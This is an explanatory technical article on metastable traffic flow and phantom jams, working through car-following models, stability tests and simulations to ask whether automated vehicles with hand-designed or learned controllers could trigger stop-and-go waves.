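# Metastable free flow and phantom jams: can automated vehicles with learned controllers trigger stop-and-go waves?

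## What is a phantom jam, and what makes free flow metastable?

A phantom jam is a traffic jam with no cause that the drivers in it can see, such as a crash, roadworks or a closed lane. Cars on a busy motorway slow down, often to a standstill, and later come out onto open road after passing through a stop-and-go wave. This wave is a band of slow or standing traffic that travels upstream, against the direction of driving. Orosz, Wilson and colleagues (2009) explain the name in *Exciting traffic jams*. A driver may meet the wave many minutes after it formed and many kilometres upstream of where it began, and so sees no cause on leaving the jam.

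Different research communities call these waves "traffic oscillations", "wide moving jams" or "shock waves" (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, *Scalable analysis of stop-and-go waves*, 2024), and *Modelling vehicle and pedestrian collective dynamics* (2024) adds "jamitons". *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) notes that researchers can produce such jams on purpose with ordinary drivers on a closed track.

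A phantom jam has a cause, though often a very small one. In some conditions, traffic recovers from light braking but jams after somewhat harder braking. Automated cars now share the road with human drivers, and some of these cars are controlled by neural networks trained on data or in simulation. How they brake, and how they respond when others brake, could therefore determine whether a jam forms.

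### From a brake tap to a standing queue

In a line of cars travelling at 100 km/h, each about a second and a half behind the next, one driver taps the brake, drops to 90 km/h and speeds up again. The driver behind responds only after a reaction time, which Orosz, Wilson and Stépán (2010), in *Traffic jams*, put at 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The gap closes in that time, so the second driver has to brake a little harder than the first, perhaps down to 88 km/h. The third driver then faces a slightly deeper dip in speed, and far enough down the line a car stops. Helbing's review, *Traffic and Related Self-Driven Many-Particle Systems*, finds the same mechanism in most traffic models. Drivers overreact, and before a car that has braked can get back to its old speed, the next one has caught up and must brake as well.

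From then on, cars pull away from the front of the queue one at a time, and others arrive at the back. The queue therefore moves backward along the road, even though every car moves forward.

Its speed follows from simple arithmetic. Helbing considers 140 to 160 vehicles per kilometre of lane the most realistic density for standing traffic, which gives each car about 6.7 metres of road. If each driver pulls away 1.5 seconds after the one ahead, the front of the queue moves back 6.7 metres every 1.5 seconds, or about 16 km/h. This agrees with measured speeds, which are 15 to 20 km/h in the 2010 review by Orosz and colleagues, 15 plus or minus 5 km/h in Helbing, and 10 to 20 km/h, depending on location, in the literature cited by Ji and colleagues. The speed varies so little within one country that Helbing compares it to a natural constant.

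In free traffic, a small perturbation (a temporary departure from steady driving, such as that first brake tap) at first drifts downstream with the cars. As it deepens, it slows, stops relative to the road, and then moves upstream. The jam therefore may not appear where the driver braked.

The queue also does not clear as soon as its cause is gone. According to Helbing, cars leave the front of a standing jam at only about two thirds of the maximum flow of free traffic. If cars join the back at a higher rate than that, the jam grows.

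### Density, flow and headway

Density is the number of vehicles on a kilometre of lane at one moment. Flow is the number that pass a fixed point in an hour, and it equals density times average speed. Twenty cars per kilometre at 100 km/h make a flow of 2,000 cars per hour. Headway is the distance from a car's front bumper to the rear bumper of the car ahead. At 20 cars per kilometre, each car has 50 metres of road on average, so if the cars are 5 metres long, the average headway is 45 metres.

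Traffic engineers plot flow against density in the flow-density diagram, or fundamental diagram. Both are zero on an empty road. As cars arrive, flow rises almost in a straight line, because everyone still drives at close to the speed they want. This is the free branch. Flow is zero again at the density of a standing jam. Helbing compares the shape of motorway data between these extremes to a mirror image of the Greek letter lambda, because the free branch continues upward past the density at which a lower, scattered, congested branch begins. Where the two branches overlap, traffic at the same density can be either fast or congested, depending on what happened earlier.

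In steady flow, every car holds a constant speed and headway. Steady flow at high speed is called free flow. Researchers use car-following models to test whether steady flow persists after a perturbation. A car-following model is a rule that gives a car's acceleration from its speed, its headway and the speed of the car ahead.

Molnar and Orosz (2024), in *Destroying Phantom Jams with Connectivity and Automation*, use a typical driver model. The simulated driver's target speed is zero at headways of 5 metres or less and rises smoothly to the limit of 30 m/s (108 km/h) at 55 metres or more. The driver accelerates or brakes in proportion to the difference between the target speed and the actual speed, and to the speed difference from the car ahead. The driver responds after a 0.6-second delay, and the car can brake at up to 7 m/s² and accelerate at up to 3 m/s².

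### Stable, unstable and metastable flow

A speed perturbation passes backward through a line of cars and can shrink or grow on the way. The gain is the size of a follower's speed perturbation divided by that of the car ahead. After fifty cars, a dip of 2 km/h fades to about 0.15 km/h if the gain is 0.95 at every car, but grows to 23 km/h if the gain is 1.05. Traffic is usually called string stable if perturbations do not amplify through it, as in *Stabilizing Traffic Flow Via Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

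Molnar and Orosz simulated a line of 49 human-driven cars behind a leader that slows down and then recovers its speed. When the drivers responded strongly to speed differences and weakly to headway, each car slowed less than the one in front, and the line soon ran smoothly again. This is stable flow, in which every perturbation dies out. When they halved the response to speed differences and doubled the response to headway, each car slowed more than the one in front, and the line ended up in stop-and-go motion. In such unstable flow, even the smallest perturbation grows.

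With another pair of settings, the line recovered when the leader slowed by 15 m/s but jammed when it slowed by 16 m/s. This flow is metastable, meaning that small perturbations die out while large ones grow into a lasting jam. The perturbation size that separates the two outcomes is the critical amplitude, which in this simulation lies between 15 and 16 m/s. That figure comes from one model with identical drivers and one shape of braking, so it should not be expected to hold on a real road. But the simulation shows that the same drivers, following the same rule, can either recover from a perturbation or form a jam, depending on its size.

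Density matters as much as driving style. Helbing and Moussaid (2008), in *Analytical Calculation of Critical Perturbation Amplitudes and Critical Densities*, describe a pattern that many models share, in which traffic is stable when sparse, metastable above a certain density and unstable above a higher one. Very dense, crawling traffic can be metastable again and finally stable. Within a metastable range, the critical amplitude is zero at the border with unstable flow and grows towards the border with stable flow, beyond which no perturbation leaves a lasting jam. As a motorway fills up in the morning, the same brake tap may therefore be harmless at seven o'clock and start a jam at half past.

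Physicists compare metastable traffic to supersaturated vapour, which stays a gas until a large enough droplet forms and then condenses around it. The term "metastable" comes from this work. Specialists in nonlinear dynamics such as Molnar and Orosz call the same behaviour "bistable", because traffic can remain in either smooth flow or a jam. Orosz and colleagues call it "excitable" in their 2009 paper. *Derivation, Properties, and Simulation of a Gas-Kinetic-Based, Non-Local Traffic Model* uses "bistability" for the model and "metastable" for real traffic in consecutive sentences.

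Engineers usually test for string stability with a calculation that holds only for small perturbations. They replace the driving rule with a linear approximation around steady flow and check that the gain stays below 1 for both slow and rapid oscillations. Traffic that passes is linearly stable, meaning it returns to steady flow after any sufficiently small perturbation. Metastable traffic also passes, so the test doesn't distinguish it from traffic that would return to steady flow even after an emergency stop.

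### Hand-designed and learned controllers

An automated car needs its own driving rule. The familiar example is adaptive cruise control (ACC), a driver-assistance system that keeps a set speed or time gap using the car's own sensors. In a hand-designed controller, an engineer writes the rule as a formula and chooses its constants. Molnar and Orosz study a hand-designed controller with almost the same form as their model of a human driver, plus terms for the speeds of cars further ahead, which the automated car receives by radio. Such rules also work outside simulation. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) reports a test of one on a Toyota RAV4 in dense traffic on the I-24 motorway near Nashville.

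A learned controller is a driving policy, usually a neural network, trained on data or by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions, receives a score and adjusts the network to score higher. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons for the same motorway. Its inputs are the car's own speed now and over the past half second, the speed of the car ahead, the gap between the two cars, and suggested speeds for the road up to a kilometre ahead. Its output is an acceleration between −3 and +1.5 m/s².

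The training ran in simulation. A leading car replayed 50-second pieces of four real drives, which the researchers picked because they contained stop-and-go waves. The automated car followed, with 24 simulated human drivers behind it. Those drivers used a standard formula, the intelligent driver model, with constants that make traffic unstable below 18 m/s (65 km/h). Energy use by the automated car and its followers lowered the score, as did hard acceleration and braking, and gaps that were too short or too long.

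If a formula controls the car, an engineer can calculate the gain from its constants before the car moves. An engineer can also calculate a network's gain for small perturbations around a given speed, but nobody chose how the network responds to a deep, sudden slowdown. That response depends on the score and on which slowdowns the training happened to include.

Most real designs mix the two kinds. Lichtlé and colleagues add a hand-written safety rule that overrides their network and brakes at the maximum allowed 3 m/s² whenever a cautious estimate of the time to collision falls to six seconds. By their formula, if a car is travelling at 30 m/s with a 50-metre gap, the network stays in control when the leader suddenly slows by 2 m/s, but the rule takes over when the leader slows by 5 m/s. Such a car can therefore have quite different gains for light and hard braking.

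### Creating, amplifying or shifting the threshold

Suppose traffic is metastable with human drivers alone, and automated cars then replace some of the human-driven ones. At a given density and penetration rate (the share of cars that are automated), the automated cars could turn smooth flow into a jam by creating a perturbation above the critical amplitude, by amplifying a smaller one until it exceeds that amplitude, or by lowering the critical amplitude.

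A single car can create a perturbation if its controller brakes unnecessarily, for instance because a sensor falsely detects an obstacle. The car then acts like the leader in the simulation above, where the disturbance fades if the leader slows by 15 m/s but grows into a jam if it slows by 16 m/s.

An amplifying car enlarges the disturbances it receives but does not create them. In the same simulated line, a car with a gain of 1.2 would turn a harmless dip of 14 m/s into one of nearly 17 m/s. There is evidence that automated cars amplify some perturbations. In *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026) fitted a car-following model to recorded trajectories and found that automated followers were more prone than human ones to amplify slow speed changes in most of the conditions they examined.

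Automated cars can raise or lower the critical amplitude of the whole traffic stream, which is the smallest disturbance that leaves a lasting jam. Cars that amplify disturbances lower it for any disturbance that starts ahead of them. Headway can matter too, because at a fixed density, every metre an automated car adds to its own headway is taken from the headways of other cars. Molnar and Orosz calculated that enough connected automated cars, with suitable controller constants, remove the metastable behaviour altogether, so that no braking event leaves a lasting jam. They designed their controller by hand and chose its constants for that purpose. A learned controller trained to reduce fuel use may raise or lower the critical amplitude without anyone intending it.

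## How can traffic absorb light braking but jam after harder braking?

A driver closing on a slower car can react to the shrinking headway and to the difference in speed. The optimal velocity model describes how strongly and how late drivers respond to each, and this is enough to produce metastable traffic. Bando and colleagues introduced the model in 1995 with drivers who react instantly, and added a reaction delay in 1998, according to *Subcritical Hopf bifurcations in a car-following model with reaction-time delay* (Orosz and Stépán, 2006). The driver model of Molnar and Orosz is a later version.

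### The model, term by term

The optimal velocity function V(h) gives the speed a driver wants at headway h. Between the 5 and 55 metres that Molnar and Orosz set as its limits, it follows an S-shaped curve:

V(h) = 30 (3x² − 2x³) m/s, where x = (h − 5)/50

The driver therefore wants to go 15 m/s at a headway of 30 metres and 26.5 m/s at 44.4 metres. The slope of the curve, V′, is the change in desired speed per metre of headway. It is zero at both ends of the curve and peaks at 0.9 per second at 30 metres. At 44.4 metres it is 0.6 per second, so a driver who loses a metre of headway wants to go 0.6 m/s slower.

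The acceleration the driver wants, u, has two terms:

u = α [V(h) − v] + β (v_ahead − v)

Here v is the driver's own speed and v_ahead is the speed of the car in front. The constant α sets how strongly the driver responds to headway, and β sets how strongly the driver responds to the speed difference. Two of the drivers that Molnar and Orosz simulate are driver S, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.8 per second, and driver B, with α = 0.4 and β = 0.5 per second.

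Suppose drivers S and B are each travelling at 26.5 m/s with a 44.4-metre headway when the car ahead suddenly drops to 20.5 m/s. The speed difference alone calls for braking of 4.8 m/s² from S and 3.0 m/s² from B. If neither speed changed for a second, the headway would shrink to 38.4 metres and the desired speed would fall to 22.3 m/s. The headway term would then add 0.4 m/s² of braking for S and 1.7 m/s² for B. Driver S therefore does most of the braking early, while B does more of it after the headway has shrunk.

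The car makes each of these adjustments 0.6 seconds late. This delay, τ, combines the driver's reaction time with the response time of the engine and brakes. Because the car can brake at up to 7 m/s² but accelerate at only up to 3 m/s², speed lost at the braking limit takes more than twice as long to regain as to lose.

### The linear test

Imagine that the car ahead speeds up and slows down slightly and regularly around a steady speed, at a frequency of ω radians per second. For such small changes an engineer can replace the curve V by its tangent, which leaves three constants:

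a = αV′,  b = α + β,  c = β

Without a delay, the follower's gain is then given by

gain² = (a² + c²ω²) / [(a − ω²)² + b²ω²]

The perturbation doesn't grow if the top of this fraction is no larger than the bottom. Multiplying out, cancelling a² and dividing by ω² turns that requirement into b² − c² − 2a + ω² ≥ 0. The last term helps with rapid oscillations but vanishes for very slow ones, so slow oscillations are the hardest to damp. Drivers who damp them damp all others too, and the test becomes

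b² − c² ≥ 2a

With the original constants put back, this is α² + 2αβ ≥ 2αV′, or

α + 2β ≥ 2V′

*Nonlinear stability and critical penetration analysis of mixed autonomous traffic* (Lin, 2026) calculates how fast very long waves grow on a ring road to derive a condition that includes this one as a special case. The response to speed differences has double weight. A steep curve V makes traffic less stable because drivers then change speed a lot for a small change in headway.

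A reaction delay leaves the condition for very slow oscillations unchanged but adds others for faster ones. From the formula that Molnar and Orosz give for the delayed response, the full requirement is

b² − c² − 2a cos ωτ + ω² − 2bω sin ωτ ≥ 0 at every frequency ω

A driver can easily pass the simple test but fail this one. With V′ = 0.6, α = 0.4 and β = 1.0, the sum α + 2β is 2.4, twice the minimum for the simple test. But with a 0.6-second delay, this driver has a gain of 1.26 for oscillations that repeat every 4.2 seconds, because the strong response comes too late and overshoots.

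### Three drivers, two verdicts

Molnar and Orosz compare drivers S and B with a third, U, at the headway where V′ = 0.6. The simple test therefore requires α + 2β to be at least 1.2.

| Driver | α | β | b² − c² | 2a | α + 2β | Linear test | Lasting jam possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 1.7 | passes | no |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 1.4 | passes | yes, after hard braking |
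| U | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.0 | fails | yes, after any braking |

S and B also pass the full requirement with the 0.6-second delay. U narrowly fails because its gain peaks at about 1.03 for oscillations lasting 28 seconds. Over 48 followers, that gain still makes a dip in speed nearly four times as deep.

The last column comes from the chart that Molnar and Orosz computed from the full model. In that chart, B lies inside the metastable region and S lies outside it. A test with only light braking would therefore not distinguish B from S.

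The curve V explains much of the difference. Whether a driver passes the linear test depends on the headway, because the slope changes along the curve. With the 0.6-second delay, U fails at headways between about 13 and 47 metres, B between 18 and 42 metres, and S between 22 and 38 metres. A headway of 44.4 metres is therefore inside U's range, where small perturbations grow. It is less than 3 metres above B's range and about 6 metres above S's.

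After light braking, B drivers stay more than 42 metres apart or come closer only briefly, and the disturbance fades. Harder braking pushes more cars well below that spacing, where each of the same drivers passes a larger disturbance to the next. Even S drivers would be unstable in traffic dense enough to hold them 30 metres apart, where the test requires 1.8 and they reach only 1.7.

### Why one threshold is 15 m/s and another 6

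When the simulation began at 30 m/s with 55-metre headways, B drivers recovered from a 15 m/s slowdown but jammed after one of 16 m/s. When Molnar and Orosz started the same drivers at 26.5 m/s with 44.4-metre headways, the line recovered after the leader slowed by 6 m/s but jammed after it slowed by 8 m/s.

The drivers had not changed, but they started much closer to the headways at which they amplify disturbances. Drivers starting at 55 metres can lose 13 metres of headway before they reach that range, compared with less than 3 metres for those starting at 44.4 metres. The slope of the desired-speed curve is also zero at 55 metres, so losing the first metre of headway hardly changes the desired speed.

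With cars 5 metres long, the two settings correspond to about 17 and 20 cars per kilometre, or flows of 1,800 and 1,930 cars per hour. The critical amplitude therefore fell by about half as flow rose by 7 per cent. Part of that fall may come from the shape of the leader's slowdown, which differed between the two pairs of runs, but the critical amplitude is expected to be lower in denser traffic.

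### The oscillation between recovery and jam

Simulations can show that a threshold exists, but not what creates it. To find the cause, Molnar and Orosz put 24 cars on a simulated ring road. A large ring behaves much like an endless straight road, and engineers have applied the idea on a real road with a "virtual ring" of cars. Molnar and Orosz used software that starts from a known motion and tracks how it changes as one constant varies in small steps. The software can also track unstable motions, which a simulation would drift away from almost immediately.

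With α fixed at 0.4, the drivers fail the linear test when β, their response to speed differences, is below about 0.4. Any perturbation then grows into an oscillation. When β is exactly at the threshold, one oscillation neither grows nor fades. This change in stability is called a Hopf bifurcation.

Whether traffic has a metastable range depends on the type of bifurcation at the stability border. If the bifurcation is supercritical, small, stable oscillations appear on the unstable side, so traffic that crosses the border develops gentle waves that gradually grow. If it is subcritical, the small oscillations appear on the stable side and are themselves unstable. Slightly weaker oscillations fade into smooth flow, while slightly stronger ones grow. Molnar and Orosz found a subcritical bifurcation.

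As β rises further above the border, this unstable oscillation becomes larger, so it takes a larger perturbation to exceed it. Eventually the branch of solutions turns back on itself at a point called a fold, where the unstable oscillation merges with a large, stable one. This stable oscillation is the stop-and-go wave, in which every car alternates between standstill and 30 m/s. Beyond the fold neither oscillation exists, so every perturbation dies out.

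Between the Hopf bifurcation and the fold, smooth flow and the stop-and-go wave are both stable. Driver B, with β = 0.5, lies in this range. The unstable oscillation between the two states determines how large a disturbance must be to turn smooth flow into a stop-and-go wave. A 6 m/s slowdown is too small, so the line of cars returns to smooth flow, but an 8 m/s slowdown is large enough to start the wave.

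The ridge is a simplified picture of the mathematics. With a reaction delay, what happens next depends on the speeds and headways of all cars throughout the last 0.6 seconds, so you can't tell from a single number which side of the ridge the traffic is on. The depth, duration and shape of the braking all affect the outcome. Molnar and Orosz also computed the ridge for a ring of 24 cars but tested it on an open line, so the computed ridge and the test results agree only approximately.

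In 2009, Orosz and colleagues worked out the shape of the unstable oscillation for 33 cars on a ring. In sparse metastable traffic, each driver holds an almost constant speed, slows briefly, and then returns to it. This drop in speed is small near the border with unstable flow. It grows as traffic gets sparser, until the lowest speed reaches zero at the fold, where a driver must almost stop to start a jam.

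### Why a reaction delay widens the range

Without a delay, whether the model has a metastable range can depend on fine details of the curve V. Orosz, Wilson and Krauskopf (2004), in *Global bifurcation investigation of an optimal velocity traffic model*, report a calculation for two cars in which the sign of the third derivative of V determines whether the Hopf bifurcation is subcritical. Nobody could determine that sign from a plot of real drivers' speeds and headways, so if metastability depended on it, the result would have little bearing on real roads.

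Orosz and Stépán extended the calculation to any number of cars and proved that the delay makes the subcritical case robust. In their 2009 computations, Orosz and colleagues found that the metastable range was much wider with a delay than without one. The range also remained however quickly drivers adjusted their speed, whereas without a delay it vanished when they adjusted quickly enough.

The fold suggests a physical reason. On a ring road, cars outside a jam keep the headway they had when they left it. Orosz and colleagues found that at the sparse end of the range, the jam shrinks to nothing when the average headway reaches this value. Drivers who react late pull away later and so have a longer headway, which lets the jam survive in sparser traffic. On an open road, late starters lower the outflow from the queue, so it takes fewer arriving cars to keep the queue going.

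The delay also moves the boundary between metastable and unstable flow. In the 2009 model, drivers react late to their headway but know their own speed instantly, and they do not respond to speed differences. For the constants used there, the delay halves the slope V′ at which a long line of cars becomes unstable, so sparser traffic can be unstable too. The fold shifts even further toward sparser traffic, which widens the metastable range between the fold and the boundary.

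### How hard must one driver brake?

Orosz and colleagues tested the threshold by making one of the 33 simulated drivers brake briefly. Smooth flow returned when the braking strength was 0.60 in the model's units, but a lasting stop-and-go wave formed when it was 0.61.

Those two printed strengths appear to be ten times too large. The paper also states that the braking lasted 5.0 units of time and lowered the speed by 0.30 in the first case and 0.305 in the second. Dividing the speed drops by the duration gives 0.060 and 0.061, which also fit the stated headways.

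Converting them to physical units requires the desired speed, which is how fast drivers want to go on an open road, and the jam headway, which is the headway at which they want to stop. The unit of acceleration is the desired speed squared divided by the jam headway, and the unit of time is the jam headway divided by the desired speed. Orosz and colleagues (2004) cite a curve fitted to Japanese motorway traffic that gives a desired speed of 32.1 m/s and a jam headway of 7.03 metres.

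With those values, a strength of 0.60 would be 88 m/s², nine times the acceleration of gravity, which no road car can reach. The corrected strengths come to 8.8 and 9.0 m/s², equivalent to an emergency stop close to the grip limit of good tyres on a dry road.

However, the same conversion gives the model a reaction delay of only 0.22 seconds, which is too short for a human driver. The 2004 paper puts reaction times at 0.5 to 2 seconds and jam headways at 2 to 15 metres. The delay rises to half a second if the desired speed is 30 m/s and the jam headway is 15 metres, the top of the paper's range.

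| | Fit to Japanese motorway traffic | Half-second reaction delay |
|---|---|---|
| Desired speed | 32.1 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Jam headway | 7.03 m | 15 m |
| Reaction delay | 0.22 s | 0.5 s |
| Duration of braking | 1.1 s | 2.5 s |
| Braking after which traffic recovers | 8.8 m/s² | 3.60 m/s² |
| Braking after which it jams | 9.0 m/s² | 3.66 m/s² |
| Speed drop in the two cases | 9.6 and 9.8 m/s | 9.0 and 9.15 m/s |

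Under the more realistic conversion, firm but ordinary braking is enough to trigger a jam, since any car can brake at 3.6 m/s² for two and a half seconds. The steady state also has a speed of 26 m/s and a spacing of 43.5 metres, close to the second setting of Molnar and Orosz, where the critical drop lay between 6 and 8 m/s. The models differ enough that some of this agreement is luck, but in both, the critical speed drop for a single braking driver is between 20 and 35 km/h.

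The gap between 3.60 and 3.66 m/s² is so narrow only because the simulated drivers are all identical and make no errors. The threshold also depends on other disturbances on the road. When four drivers spread around the ring braked at once, each had to lose 0.40 units of speed, or 12 m/s on the second conversion, to set off four separate jams. The jams then merged or dissolved extremely slowly until one was left.

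### What limits on braking change

The later model limits braking to 7 m/s², which rules out the emergency stop in the first column of the table, but a driver can still lose 9.8 m/s by braking at that limit for 1.4 seconds instead of 1.1. The longer braking leaves a different gap ahead, which may shift the threshold slightly.

The limit matters more for the cars behind. The 2009 model lets a following driver brake harder than tyres allow. *On the global dynamics of connected vehicle systems* (Kiss, Avedisov and colleagues, 2019) compared the same traffic with and without limits of 6 m/s² on braking and 3 m/s² on acceleration. Small oscillations were identical in both cases because no car reached a limit. Large oscillations, in which cars did reach a limit, were smaller with the limits than without them.

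In the cases above, the unstable oscillation starts at the border where smooth flow loses stability, so an engineer who finds that border knows where to look for metastable traffic. With limited acceleration, Kiss and colleagues also found stop-and-go oscillations that were not connected to any such border. Smooth flow could be linearly stable at every headway in the working range, yet a large enough perturbation still led to a lasting wave. Passing the linear test at every density therefore does not rule out a jam. The ring they studied had only three cars, one of them automated, so the size of the effect in long lines is uncertain.

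### Do other drivers and other models behave the same way?

Real drivers differ from one another, so Molnar and Orosz also gave each simulated driver random constants instead of identical ones, with α between 0.2 and 0.6, β between 0.25 and 0.75, and a delay between 0.3 and 0.9 seconds. In all three sets of drivers they show, the line recovered from one perturbation and jammed after a slightly different one, and they report the same for several other random sets. They also found both outcomes, with a 0.9-second delay, when they replaced the optimal velocity model with the intelligent driver model, which Lichtlé and colleagues used for the human drivers in their training simulation.

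In *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves*, Huang and Hu (2025) simulated drivers who each choose the action that best balances progress at a preferred speed against the perceived risk of a collision over the next 1.3 seconds, rather than following a fixed formula for acceleration. They took the model's constants from recorded car movements in an experiment with 22 cars on a ring.

This model also has two metastable ranges, from 82 to 90 and from 134 to 146 cars per kilometre. On the simulated 314-metre ring, the first range amounts to about 26 to 28 cars, so adding only a few cars takes traffic from stable to unstable. Cars travel faster on average in smooth flow than in the stop-and-go wave in the first range, but slower in the second, where the average headway is shorter than a car.

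Huang and Hu's result makes it unlikely that metastability is an artifact of the optimal velocity curve. It doesn't establish how wide the metastable range is on a real motorway. That width varies greatly between models and depends on reaction times, which differ between drivers.

### Adding connected automated vehicles

Molnar and Orosz then replaced some of the human drivers with connected automated vehicles. Each one follows the rule

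u = α [V(h) − v] + β₁ (v_ahead − v) + βₘ (vₘ − v)

where vₘ is the speed, received by radio, of the next automated car, m places ahead. The first two terms are those of a human driver, although here V is a straight line between 5 and 55 metres. The third lets the car start to slow before the car directly in front of it has done so. Every mth car on the ring is automated, so m = 3 means a penetration rate of 33 per cent and m = 2 means 50 per cent.

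The study deliberately uses poor human drivers, with α = 0.1, β = 0.6 and a reaction delay of one second. These drivers pass the simple linear test, with 1.3 against the required 1.2, but the long delay makes them fail the full requirement. Their gain reaches about 1.22 for oscillations that repeat every seven seconds. Six of these drivers in a row more than triple such an oscillation, and the automated car behind them has to compensate for this amplification.

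Molnar and Orosz found that, at 33 per cent, a controller could pass the linear test and still leave traffic metastable. With β₁ = 0.25 and βₘ = 0.1, for example, the ring could settle into a full stop-and-go wave, whereas with both constants at 0.3 no lasting jam was possible. At 50 per cent, more combinations of β₁ and βₘ passed the linear test and a smaller proportion of those left traffic metastable, but an engineer would still have to avoid the ones that did.

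They also simulated open lines of cars with both constants at 0.3. Traffic smoothed out when 17, 25, 33 or 50 per cent of the cars were automated. It was unstable below about 15 per cent, when six or more human drivers separated one automated car from the next. This threshold is for the worst-case drivers they chose, and better drivers would need fewer automated cars among them. But the simulation spaces the automated cars evenly, while on a real road some would bunch together and others would have long stretches of human drivers ahead of them.

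Lin gets a similar figure, a critical penetration rate of about 17 per cent, in a model that spreads the effect of automation evenly over all cars. The agreement means little, because Lin's figure depends on different constants and comes from a linear calculation, which finds where small perturbations stop growing. Traffic just above that rate could still be metastable.

Most of the benefit in the study by Molnar and Orosz comes from the radio link. On the ring, they could remove metastability only if the automated cars responded to a car beyond the one directly ahead. In the open-line simulations without the link, automated cars using the best constants from earlier experiments failed to smooth traffic when they made up 17, 25 or 33 per cent of vehicles, and succeeded only at 50 per cent. Kiss and colleagues also found a benefit from looking further ahead on their three-car ring. A car that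 used only the speed and distance of the car ahead could not eliminate metastability with reasonable constants, but moderate constants were enough once it also received the speed of the car beyond that.

The link reaches only a few hundred metres. At 26.5 m/s, the sixth car ahead is about 300 metres away, so at penetration rates near the 15 per cent limit, many automated cars would be out of range of each other.

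All of these controllers are hand-designed, with constants chosen to avoid metastable traffic, so the results do not carry over directly to learned controllers. Many automated cars also rely only on their own sensors, so they are more like the unconnected cars in these simulations than the connected ones.

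## Do other theories of traffic also predict a threshold?

Several theories besides the optimal velocity model explain how traffic breaks down. Some model traffic as a fluid or as random moves on a grid, some divide it into three phases, and some add random errors to a stable driving rule. In all of them, free flow can last a long time and still break down. They differ in what has to happen first, and so in what an automated car would have to do to cause a jam.

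### A dense patch in a fluid

A fluid-like model describes traffic by its density and average speed at each point on the road, rather than by individual cars. Helbing reviews the version that Kerner and Konhäuser published in 1993 and 1994. One of its equations conserves the number of cars, so density rises wherever more arrive than leave. The other adjusts the average speed, with some lag, towards the speed drivers choose at the local density, and reduces it where density increases ahead.

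Small perturbations grow in this model when

ρ |dV/dρ| > √θ

Here ρ is the density, V(ρ) is the speed drivers choose at that density, and θ sets how strongly they respond to denser traffic ahead. A steep V makes traffic unstable, as in the optimal velocity model.

Kerner and Konhäuser found four critical densities that separate the stable, metastable and unstable ranges described earlier. In the lower metastable range, a large enough perturbation produces a single jam. In the unstable range, the edge of one jam disturbs traffic enough to start another downstream, and this repeats until too few cars are left to form another jam, producing an irregular series.

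The critical amplitude in this model is a rise in density. The perturbation is a short stretch of bunched-up cars, balanced by a thinner stretch just downstream so that no cars are added. A long, gentle wave first shrinks to this compact shape, which then acts as the nucleus of a jam. A gap in traffic, such as one left by many cars taking an exit, can also start a jam because the drivers behind speed up into the gap and then have to brake.

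### How a ramp keeps producing jams

Helbing considers the ring-road results misleading because researchers can fill a ring to any density, but not an open road. Arriving traffic, however heavy, cannot push a uniform open road into the linearly unstable range, so spontaneous jams should be rare there. This does not hold for roads with ramps, hills or lane closures.

In 1999 Helbing, Treiber and colleagues mapped what forms near a simulated on-ramp for each combination of main-road flow and ramp flow. They triggered congestion by sending a fully developed jam past the ramp. Their map, the phase diagram, depends largely on the total flow downstream of the ramp:

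- At low total flow, even a full jam dissolves.
- At higher flow, one jam survives and either stays at the ramp or travels upstream.
- Once the total exceeds the outflow from congested traffic, congestion spreads along the road.
- Above the maximum flow the road can carry, traffic breaks down without any perturbation.

All congestion below that maximum needs a perturbation to start it, so Helbing argues that technical measures could prevent it by suppressing perturbations.

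One of the spreading states is "triggered stop-and-go" traffic. A jam travelling upstream past the ramp leaves a small perturbation, which drifts downstream, as small perturbations do, then grows into a new jam and travels back upstream. Helbing calls this return the "boomerang effect". When the new jam passes the ramp, it leaves another perturbation. Drivers far upstream meet one jam after another, with free-flowing traffic in between and no visible cause, although a single large perturbation started the series.

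Some traffic models have no metastable range. According to Helbing, Krauß compared a family of car-following models and found metastable flow only when drivers accelerated fairly gently and braked moderately. If acceleration was strong relative to braking, traffic was always stable. If drivers could brake very hard, jams formed, but free flow was never metastable.

In *Three-phase traffic theory and two-phase models with a fundamental diagram*, Treiber, Kesting and Helbing (2010) used the intelligent driver model with a desired time gap of 1 second and comfortable braking of 1.3 m/s². At the road's maximum flow, traffic was metastable with a maximum acceleration of 1.2 m/s² and linearly unstable below 0.93 m/s². Above 1.3 m/s², the model produced no waves. A designer could therefore move simulated traffic from one regime to another by slightly changing a car's maximum acceleration.

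### Slow starts on a grid

Cellular automata replace the equations with a grid of cells and partly random rules for how cars move along it. In the Nagel-Schreckenberg model, each cell is 7.5 metres long and holds at most one car, and each step lasts about a second. At every step, a car speeds up by one cell per second, to at most five, then slows if the gap ahead is too short. With probability p, it then slows by another cell per second before moving.

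Jams form in this model, but cars leave them at close to the maximum flow, which makes metastable states very hard to find. In *Metastable States in Cellular Automata for Traffic Flow*, Barlovic, Santen and colleagues (1998) changed only the probability that a stationary car fails to start, raising it to p₀. With p₀ at 3/4 and p at 1/64, a driver at the front of a queue waits four seconds on average before pulling away.

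If 100 cars start evenly spaced on a ring of 1,000 cells (7.5 km), they all move at about 4.98 cells per second (135 km/h), and the flow is 1,790 cars per hour.

Now start the same 100 cars in one solid queue. While a driver waits four seconds, the car ahead covers 19.9 cells, so moving cars end up 20.9 cells apart, counting the cell each one occupies. If F cars are moving and the others stand one to a cell, then

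20.9 F + (100 − F) = 1,000

This gives F ≈ 45. The other 55 cars stand in a queue about 410 metres long. The flow is 810 cars per hour, less than half that of the other case, even though the road, density and rules are the same.

The four-second wait exaggerates the effect. The jammed branch begins at 6 cars per kilometre with that wait, but at 16 by the same formula with the 1.5 seconds used earlier for real queues. The shorter wait narrows the range of densities with two possible flows but doesn't eliminate it.

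Free flow ends by chance here. Where cars are close together, one random slowdown can force the next driver to brake, and several in a row can bring a car to a halt. In one run, Barlovic and colleagues put 60 cars on a 3-km ring, and traffic flowed smoothly for about 93,000 steps, or 26 hours, before it jammed. Such a series of slowdowns is more likely to occur somewhere on a longer road, so they expect that on an infinitely long road, smooth flow would not last at any density where a jam can persist.

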